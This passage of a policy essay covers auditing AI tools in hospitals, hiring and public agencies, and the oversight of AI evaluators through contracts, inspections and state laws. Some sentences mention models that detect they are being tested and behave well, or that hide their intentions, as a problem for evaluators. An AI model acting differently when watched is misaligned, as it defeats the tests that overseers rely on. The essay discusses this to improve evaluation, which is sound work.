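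The hospital can complete few of these steps without the vendor's cooperation, and it has the most leverage before it signs. MiDAS, the automated fraud detection system that Michigan's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013, is a cautionary example. Within two years it had led to fraud charges against more than 40,000 people, and the agency demanded roughly five times the benefits they had received, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The state's auditor general later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings, and 93 per cent did not involve fraud. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that the state settled a class action covering about 3,000 people for $20 million.

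The agency also relied on its vendor, FAST Enterprises, for the data that state auditors requested, and Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditors did not receive usable records. In its response to *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the agency said that an ageing system and "vendor dependence" had limited its ability to make necessary changes. One set of changes it requested in June 2022 was still under legal review in December 2023. By then it had chosen Deloitte to build a $78 million replacement. In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), the agency listed easier access to its own data as one advantage of the new system.

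The agency, like the vendor, was an obstacle to outside scrutiny. During a dispute with the auditors in January 2023, its director said she did not want to take experts off their work on payment waivers to prepare new data (WKAR, *Report finds UIA ineffective in processing unemployment claims during pandemic*, 2023). A buyer with good contractual rights still needs staff with time to use them.

By contrast, *Applied and Filtered* (2026) independently audited a public employment agency's working system using five years of real decisions, which let it follow differences between groups through each stage of recruitment and over time. It notes that such audits of public systems in use are rare.

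If a contract does not provide access, a court may have to. In Idaho, people with developmental disabilities sued after an automated tool cut their care budgets without explanation. The court ordered the state to disclose the training data, the weight of each variable, and each person's inputs and results, and to redesign the tool and test it regularly. A contract can secure much of this without years of litigation. The main terms a buyer needs are:

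- **Data:** The buyer can export every input, score, version number and staff response in a usable format, within a fixed time and without a further fee.
- **Documentation:** The vendor explains what it trained and tested the tool on, and supplies known faults and results for different groups.
- **Testing:** The buyer, an evaluator it chooses and any public auditor may test the tool and publish the findings.
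- **Changes:** The vendor gives notice of each new version, say 30 days ahead, with a list of changes. The buyer can test it first and keep the old version running in the meantime.
- **Incidents:** The vendor reports serious problems at other customers' sites.
- **Repairs:** The vendor must fix serious faults by a deadline, and the buyer may check the fix.
- **Exit:** The buyer can suspend the tool without a penalty and take its records when the contract ends.

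Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test, not just a fairness score* also recommends that public contracts guarantee access to documentation, change logs and incident reports. The data and exit terms seem the hardest to do without. A buyer with complete records can hire someone to analyse them even if the vendor is unhelpful, and the option to stop paying lets the buyer press the vendor to cooperate.

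Vendors may object that documentation would expose trade secrets, but most of a local test requires only the tool's inputs, scores and version numbers, which reveal little about its design. An evaluator can examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement. A vendor may also be unable to describe the training of a language model that it licenses from a larger company. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on them. A hospital that buys the finished product would still need its vendor to pass on the relevant parts.

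### Monitoring, and when to test again

A tool can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off Epic's sepsis model because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) attributes the alerts to changes in who was in hospital during the pandemic. This kind of change, called drift, is usually slower than it was in 2020 and so easier to miss.

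The easiest way to notice drift is to watch the inputs and the number of alerts, since the hospital knows both immediately. The invented hospital admits about 230 patients a week. If the model normally raises an alert for 18 per cent of them and nothing has changed, the weekly figure should fall between about 13 and 23 per cent in 19 weeks out of 20. One week outside that range means little, but two in a row would happen by chance only about once in 400 pairs of weeks, so the owner should then look for a cause, such as a new laboratory machine or an outbreak of flu.

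Accuracy takes longer to measure, and measuring it becomes harder once staff act on the alerts. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient gets antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. A tool that prevents many cases can therefore appear to be getting worse. Clinicians can partly correct for this by reviewing a sample of alerts and judging whether each was reasonable when it appeared. The hospital should also record how often staff dismiss alerts, because even an accurate tool doesn't help patients if staff ignore it.

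The owner should write down the events that trigger another evaluation before the tool goes live.

| Trigger | How the owner finds out | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | The vendor's notice, and a version number stored with every score | Repeat the test on stored cases, and run the new version in the background if the results differ |
| New users or patients, such as a children's ward | Nobody may extend the tool's use without the owner's approval | Compare the settings again and test on the new group |
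| New connected tools or data sources | The IT department asks before it connects anything | Check the inputs, then run the whole system in the background |
| An incident | Staff, complaints or the vendor | Suspend the tool if the harm is serious, and test similar cases |
| Drift in the data | Weekly figures outside the agreed range | Find the cause, and repeat the local test if the change lasts |
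| A year without any of these | The calendar | Test on the past year's patients |

The stored cases are last year's records with the clinicians' verdicts attached. Running a new version on them shows the effect of the software change alone, since the patients are the same. Running the old version on recent patients shows how the patients have changed. The hospital should not share the stored cases with the vendor, which might train the next version on them.

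In 2020, developers made untested changes to the Michigan agency's systems for new pandemic benefits and introduced an error in the order of processing. Between 5 April and 19 May, people could file a claim and get a first payment on the same day, before the fraud software had checked the claim. Running a few dozen made-up claims through the altered system might have exposed the error. The agency was under exceptional pressure, with up to 77 times the usual number of weekly claims, but even a short test would have been better than none. The governor later ordered the agency to use the fraud software consistently and not to suspend it without a department director's approval.

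The plan should also include conditions for withdrawing the tool, because people are reluctant to give up software they have paid for and got used to. The invented hospital might decide to stop showing alerts if the model finds fewer than a quarter of sepsis cases, or misses far more cases in one group than in others. It can keep the model running in the background while someone investigates. Staff need to still be able to spot sepsis without the tool, or switching it off will seem too dangerous even when it works badly.

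### A yearly audit required by law

A fixed date is the simplest trigger to enforce, and New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, uses one by requiring a bias audit every year. Employers that use a covered hiring or promotion tool must arrange the audit, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but need not cover age, disability or care work. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a very poor result complies by publishing it, although the employer may still be breaking discrimination law.

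The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people had reached.

The employer in the hiring case has a recruiter reread only every tenth rejected application. The score alone decides the other nine, so the law would probably apply. If the employer instead told recruiters to give the score and the CV equal weight, it could conclude that the law does not apply, even if recruiters who saw a low score barely glanced at the CV, and nobody outside the company could easily tell.

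*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them, and notes that only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have used no covered tool, decided that theirs was exempt, or broken the law, and it is impossible to tell which from their websites. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that it is exempt, because publishing the ratio could help an applicant sue. The published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

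*Auditing Work* (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to establish an effective system of audits. The law left key terms unclear, so auditors, vendors and employers decided in practice what it meant. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool, and auditors struggled to get data.

The city agency responsible for the law did little to make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also found that the agency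 had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Waiting for complaints is a poor strategy, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know has scored them. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. These changes should help it find bad audits, but they will do less about employers that publish nothing, unless the agency also investigates companies at random. The city could require every employer that scores applicants with software to file a short statement naming the tool and, if it claims an exemption, the reason. An official could then ask to see how recruiters use the scores.

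Self-reporting has also weakened oversight of the city's own tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors were concerned that agencies themselves report which AI tools they use, and that some risk assessments are voluntary. A self-reported inventory is most likely to omit tools that nobody at the agency thinks of as AI.

### Small organisations and shared testing

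Testing a tool takes a small hospital much of the same work as a large one, so it costs more per patient. A small hospital may also have too few cases. With 2,000 admissions a year and the same 4 per cent rate of sepsis, it would see about 80 cases. If a tenth of those patients belonged to a minority group, the bias test for that group would rest on eight people, too few for a precise result.

Ten such hospitals together would have 800 cases, 80 of them in the minority group. They could pay one team to question the vendor, write the test and analyse the data. They could also negotiate together as one larger customer. A hospital association or a state health department could organise this. Nong and colleagues call for policies that provide technical support, assessment tools and training, to avoid a new divide between hospitals that can use these models safely and those that can't.

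Shared testing cannot replace the local steps entirely, because a tool can perform well on average across ten hospitals and still fail at one of them. Each hospital would still need its own results, even if they are imprecise, and a short background run to check its data connections and count the alerts. These checks require relatively few resources, and the errors they are meant to find are mostly local. The group should also publish its method, since a mistake in a shared test would affect all ten hospitals.

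Small employers that use the same hiring product could share an evaluation in the same way, with a separate ratio for each employer that has enough applicants. If the vendor pays, the employers should still choose the evaluator and own the results.

Organisations that can't afford even this can still limit what the tool does. A small clinic might let it suggest which patients a nurse should call first, as long as the nurse calls everyone by the end of the day. If a tool would save money only by deciding who gets care or an interview without anyone checking its decisions, an organisation that can't afford to test it should not buy it.

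## Who checks the evaluators

The employer in the hiring case chose a firm that does no other business with the vendor, but an independent firm can still do poor work. No institution certifies AI evaluators yet, and nobody has settled what a certificate should require, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Poor work can also go unnoticed. In New York City, the agency that enforces the hiring law missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found in published bias audits.

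### Five checks

Professions such as accountancy and forensic science use several kinds of check, because each one misses something.

| Check | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for methods | A standards body sets minimum requirements for planning, testing and reporting | It rules out methods that cannot support the conclusion, however carefully someone applies them |
| Certification of individuals | Evaluators take tests of their skill and renew their certificates regularly | It catches people who misapply a sound method |
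| Recognition of organisations | An oversight body examines an organisation's staffing, finances, security and record-keeping | It catches skilled people whose employer has a conflict of interest or can't protect secrets |
| Inspection of finished work | Inspectors reopen completed evaluations and compare the conclusions with the evidence | It catches a qualified organisation that did a particular job badly |
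| Withdrawal of recognition | The oversight body suspends or removes an organisation | It stops an organisation that keeps making mistakes after inspectors have pointed them out |

Suppose the hiring firm's analyst calculates one impact ratio for all the vendor's customers, which hides a problem at one of them. A standard could require a separate ratio for each employer, and an exam could test whether the analyst knows how to calculate it. The body that recognises the firm could ask whether its director hopes to work for the vendor, which neither the standard nor the exam would reveal. Even a skilled analyst at a firm without conflicts may use last year's data by mistake, and this will probably go unnoticed unless somebody rechecks the file.

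Kalkar and colleagues want separate institutions to do this work. In particular, the body that recognises evaluators should not carry out evaluations, because it would then have to judge its own work. For individuals, they suggest a certificate modelled on those for privacy professionals. Holders of one of those certificates must renew it every two years, which is a long time in a field where the leading developers release a new model about every two months. They also suggest hiding test cases in evaluators' ordinary work, as the Houston forensic laboratory does, since someone who passes an exam may still take shortcuts on a busy day.

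### What the ISO standards leave open

Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish technical standards that cover parts of this chain. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. An auditor might confirm that the hiring vendor has a procedure for testing each update. The certificate would not show that version 4.2 treats women fairly, because a vendor can follow a sensible procedure and still sell a biased product.

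ISO/IEC 17025 is the general standard for the competence of testing laboratories, so it is closer to what the hiring firm does. Kalkar and colleagues cite it when they distinguish applying a method properly from showing that the method can support the intended claim. A chemistry laboratory can check its method on a sample whose contents it already knows. AI evaluators can sometimes do the same with a model with a deliberately planted fault, but for many questions they have no such model. The standard also doesn't settle how much elicitation is enough, or how to interpret good behaviour from a model that detects signs of being tested.

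A third standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers organisations that run proficiency tests. It could help make a test of AI evaluators fair and consistent, but someone with knowledge of AI would still have to write the test cases and know the right answers.

### What the state laws build

California passed two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will recognise "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), evaluators with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, the application requirements and the procedures for suspending an organisation, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB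 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses that term for audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot with up to five organisations. The bill analysis by the legislature's research office describes it in detail (OLR, 2026). Ohio's HB 628 would create a voluntary licence, but as of October 2026 Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced rather than passed.

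| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Connecticut HB 5222 | Ohio HB 628 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted | Enacted, with a register by 2029 | Enacted, with a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 | Introduced in December 2025 |
| Who grants recognition | Government Operations Agency | The same agency, through the register | Commissioner of Consumer Protection | Attorney general |
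| Main criteria | Expertise, sound risk assessment, control of conflicts, and independence from the company under assessment | Required information and a fee, then rules on independence and reporting | Measurable risk targets, methods, qualified staff, and policies on independence | Independence from the AI industry and rigorous methods |
| Must anyone use a recognised evaluator? | No | Covered audits need a registered auditor | No | The licence is voluntary |
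| Legal benefit | An audit that follows an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm, but does not decide it | The auditor may sell covered audits | A company can use its verification as evidence in some private lawsuits | None that Kalkar and colleagues list |
| Grounds for removal | Include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity | Breaking the law's rules | Include misleading verification, and harm that exposes a serious flaw in the programme | Lost independence or obsolete methods |

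Illinois will require large developers to undergo audits from 2028 but names no authority to decide who is qualified to perform them. California will have such an authority, but SB 813 states that no company has to hire an IVO. A developer in Illinois could choose an auditor from California's list, which would give the public some evidence of the auditor's competence.

California's register seems to show less about competence. The official summary of AB 1405 describes information that auditors must supply, but no test of skill. The register will still help customers find out who is in business and give people a place to report misconduct. AB 1405 also usefully forbids a registered auditor to seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. In a covered audit, this would forbid job talks like those between a METR evaluator and Anthropic during the November assessment.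 An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that waiting period, an auditor can apply as soon as the audit ends.

Connecticut gives applicants a lot of influence over the standard they will apply. Each applicant describes the harms it wants to prevent and proposes a definition of acceptable risk, with ways to measure it and target levels. In a press release from Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, the law professor Gillian Hadfield says that in the general model "government sets the safety outcomes" and licensed experts verify them. In Connecticut's pilot, though, the state mostly approves or rejects outcomes that the experts propose. This lets an organisation that knows a field well set a sensible target where officials have none. It could also let companies choose whichever of the five organisations has the easiest target.

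None of the enacted laws, as these documents describe them, requires routine inspection of finished evaluations. SB 813 calls for yearly reports from IVOs on their methods and on changes in their funding and governance that affect their independence. Connecticut's organisations must share data with the attorney general and submit yearly reports. AB 1405 lets people report misconduct and lets the agency investigate. These measures could uncover a serious scandal, but would probably miss an error such as an analyst using the wrong file. New York's enforcement agency also relied mainly on complaints.

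An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a dedicated commission. According to a California Assembly analysis, the commission would have published minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for emerging best practice. The enacted law gives the work to an existing agency, which must consult working groups and align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. Using an existing agency is cheaper and quicker than setting up a commission, but the agency will have many other tasks.

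### How financial auditors are inspected

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. The board is a nonprofit. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and approves its budget. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

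The PCAOB checks quality by reviewing parts of completed audits. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which inspectors would examine a mixture of evaluations picked at random, evaluations with serious consequences, and cases that drew credible complaints. For each, they would reach one of three decisions:

- **Accepted:** The conclusions follow from the evidence.
- **Accepted with corrections:** The evaluator must fix specified problems by a deadline.
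- **Materially deficient:** The evaluator must repeat the analysis or do more testing at its own expense if its conclusions lack support.

Serious or repeated failures would stop new assignments and lead to a review of the evaluator's recognition.

If inspectors chose the hiring firm's report, they could recalculate the impact ratio from the employer's records and compare the final scope with the plan written before testing. They might find that the firm dropped the warehouse jobs at the vendor's request without recording why. The reported ratio would be correct for the remaining jobs, so someone who read only the report would have no reason to suspect a problem.

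Random selection is important because evaluators cannot predict which evaluations will be inspected, but a small sample can miss serious errors. Suppose a firm completes 40 evaluations a year, four of them with serious errors. If inspectors pick five at random, the chance that they will see at least one of the four is about 43 per cent. With ten, it rises to about 70 per cent. Inspectors can find more problems by also choosing evaluations because of complaints or serious cases, but the inspected evaluations are then unrepresentative. Finding faults in a third of them doesn't mean that a third of all evaluations are faulty. The oversight body should therefore publish the results of the random sample separately.

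Inspectors of AI evaluations would face some problems that inspectors of financial audits mostly don't. A model may have changed or disappeared by the time they arrive, so evaluators need to keep full logs, and developers may need to preserve a copy of the model. There are also detailed rules for how a company should report its income, but none for when the risk from a model is "low". Inspectors can still check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's February risk report.

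An inspection regime also depends on a credible threat to withdraw an evaluator's recognition. When very few teams can run a test, an oversight body will be reluctant to remove any of them. It could instead suspend a team only from that kind of test, or let the team continue under close supervision while a replacement learns the job.

The oversight body does not have to be part of the government. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees through expert review, published criteria, regular reassessment and formal appeals. A body outside government may be able to pay specialists more and could be better protected from political changes. But AI evaluation has far fewer experts than engineering, so reviewers are more likely to know the people they review. An AI oversight body would therefore need a public authority to approve its budget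 and standards, as the PCAOB has.

### Can officials recognise evaluators before the methods are ready?

State recognition may make an evaluator's methods look more reliable than they are. Many of the most important evaluation methods are still unsettled. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol covered a very wide range, which official recognition would not have narrowed. BSA, the software industry's trade association, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 partly because AI auditing is immature (*Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025).

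To limit the problem, SB 813 requires the agency to state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Few customers will read the statement. They are more likely to see "assessed by a state-designated organisation" in a vendor's brochure and take it as approval of the product.

Kalkar and colleagues have a better answer, which is to phase in the requirements. At first, the oversight body would check what it can already verify, such as technical skill, knowledge of the field and documented quality control. It would require validated methods only once they exist. Until then, an evaluator with no reliable method for a question would have to say so in its report. A small firm could meet the early requirements with detailed protocols and declarations of conflicts of interest, without its own compliance department.

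Recognition should also specify the kind of work it covers. In Kalkar and colleagues' example, an organisation qualified to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess a model's hacking ability. The hiring firm might earn recognition for calculating impact ratios but not for judging whether a language model hides its intentions.

This suggests starting official recognition with evaluators who do work like the hiring firm's, where two competent teams should get the same answer from the same records. Lawmakers have been more interested in catastrophic risks, for which the methods are less settled. There is still a reason to recognise evaluators of those risks early, because developers will publish the evaluators' findings either way. Even if nobody can yet validate such an evaluator's measurements, an oversight body can check whether it keeps good records,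 protects secrets and discloses conflicts of interest.

Other fields review their methods as well as the people who use them. Forensic scientists conduct "scientific foundation reviews", which examine how much evidence supports a technique and where it stops working. The US nuclear regulator's guidance includes comparing the predictions of computerised reactor models with experimental data. AI methods would need such reviews repeatedly, since a test that worked on last year's models may fail on a model that recognises the test. Under Ohio's bill, an organisation could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, but a regulator would need its own technical staff to notice that in time.

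### A field where everyone knows each other

Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have close ties to staff at the companies that build them. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen and two co-authors, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often share friends, former employers and ideas about which risks matter, and the researchers warn of an ideological "monoculture". Evaluators could follow every rule on conflicts of interest and still overlook a risk that nobody in these circles takes seriously.

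Oversight bodies need experts too, so they may hire from the same group as evaluators do. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but the law lists consumer, labour and civil society organisations only among those the agency should consult "as appropriate". Some of the proposals also come from people with a stake in the outcome. Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which a body that audits auditors might one day inspect.

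The states' bills differ in how independent an evaluator must be. Under SB 813, the main test is whether an organisation is independent of the company it is assessing. According to an analysis by the California Senate, an earlier version listed independence from the AI industry as a whole, as Ohio's bill does. The broader rule would help with the monoculture, since an evaluator that depends on the industry's goodwill may be lenient even with a company that has never paid it. If a state applied the rule strictly, though, it might exclude most of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

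Waiting periods are a more practical remedy for some of this. Brundage and colleagues want them both when evaluators join developers and when developers' staff become evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues put more weight on bringing in other kinds of expertise. They cite a proposal for testing accessibility that would include disabled people in the testing team and try the tool in homes, workplaces and public spaces. Recognizing evaluators for specific kinds of work makes it easier to bring in such expertise, because a specialist in disability or recruitment could qualify without being an expert on everything else.

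Neither remedy removes shared beliefs, and Kalkar and colleagues admit they do not know how to measure ideological conflicts. They ask for neutrality in how evaluators work. Evaluators may have strong opinions about AI, but they must keep a record that connects each finding to the evidence. A statistician or forensic scientist with no ties to the AI industry could inspect that record. This reviewer might not know which dangers the evaluator forgot to consider, but could tell whether a conclusion goes further than the data.

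### Evaluations as a shield in court

Voluntary recognition has to offer companies some benefit, because they might otherwise see little reason to pay for an evaluation that could embarrass them. A state can offer help in a lawsuit, for example, but the risk is that companies will then buy evaluations mainly for that help.

SB 813 seems more open to this than Connecticut's law. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result, so the company can still choose an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. If someone later sues over harm from the tool, an audit's compliance with an identified standard is relevant evidence. The law does not distinguish between an audit that found nothing wrong and one whose warnings the company ignored. The person suing could presumably cite those warnings, but would first have to obtain the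 report.

Connecticut sets tighter limits. A company can use its verification in its defence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage from an AI model, and only if the case concerns a risk that the state approved the verifying organisation to assess. The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the organisation or failed to make a correction the organisation required. It cannot use the verification to defend itself against the attorney general or a state agency.

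In the hiring case, a rejected applicant would probably sue over discrimination and lost wages rather than an injury, so Connecticut's benefit would not help the employer. This limit protects applicants, but it also gives employers less reason to volunteer. The official evaluation of Connecticut's pilot may look at how many companies took part, which would provide some evidence of this effect. The evaluation is due by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot begins, and few lawsuits that test the evidence rule are likely to have finished by then.

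Kalkar and colleagues generally argue that findings should be evidence, and that courts and regulators should decide what follows from them. The evidence would be more trustworthy if a pooled fund chose the evaluator. Judges and juries would also need to see the report's scope, because a verification of version 4.2 is little evidence about harm from version 4.3, and the vendor's lawyer has no reason to mention the difference.

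### Disputes over access

A company can also weaken an evaluation by withholding evidence and then presenting the limited findings as a clean result. Kalkar and colleagues would have a neutral arbitration authority decide what the company must hand over.

Suppose the hiring firm asks for the past decisions on which the vendor trained its tool. The firm would record the request, the reason for it and how a refusal would affect the evaluation. The vendor could object that the data contain personal information and offer summary figures instead. If they could not agree, the arbitrator would make a binding decision on whether the figures were good enough to answer the evaluation's question or the firm needed the records themselves, perhaps on a secure computer at the vendor's office. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms can similarly ask to amend a request for data and propose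 another way to meet it.

The procedure would also protect companies. The oversight body would check that requests are proportionate to the question and the risk, and that the evaluator can keep the material secure. An evaluator that mishandled secrets could lose its recognition and face legal penalties. A developer would then have less reason to refuse a request just for fear of a leak.

Arbitration has to be quick to be useful. If a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, a ruling that takes two months comes too late. A deadline of a few working days would suit most cases, with access continuing in the meantime for everything not in dispute. The arbitrator cannot produce records that nobody kept, so the evaluator would have to report the gap.

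SB 813 creates no such arbitrator. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that dislikes a ruling may be able to end the evaluation. Binding arbitration therefore works best where the law requires an evaluation, or where the company has agreed by contract to accept the ruling and to let the evaluator make public any withdrawal by the company.

### When the evaluator is at fault

If the firm evaluating the hiring tool carelessly passes a biased one, and the employer relies on its report for a year, someone has to decide whether the firm should pay for any of the harm. Kalkar and colleagues report that under the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a licensed firm that was merely careless would owe nothing.

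There is a case for protecting evaluators from some liability. Millions of people may use a frontier model, so one mistaken conclusion about it could lead to claims far larger than the evaluator's budget. Insurers might refuse to cover such work, or charge premiums that only large consulting firms could afford. Fear of lawsuits could also lead evaluators to write reports too heavily qualified to be useful.

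But broad immunity would remove one of the main reasons to be careful, and oversight would then depend mostly on inspection and the threat of withdrawal. A narrower rule could protect evaluators who followed their recorded plan, met the applicable standard and disclosed what they could not test. Brundage and colleagues attach a similar condition to their proposed safe harbours. This rule would protect an evaluator who honestly missed a well-hidden fault, but not one who reported that the employer's records looked fine without ever opening them.
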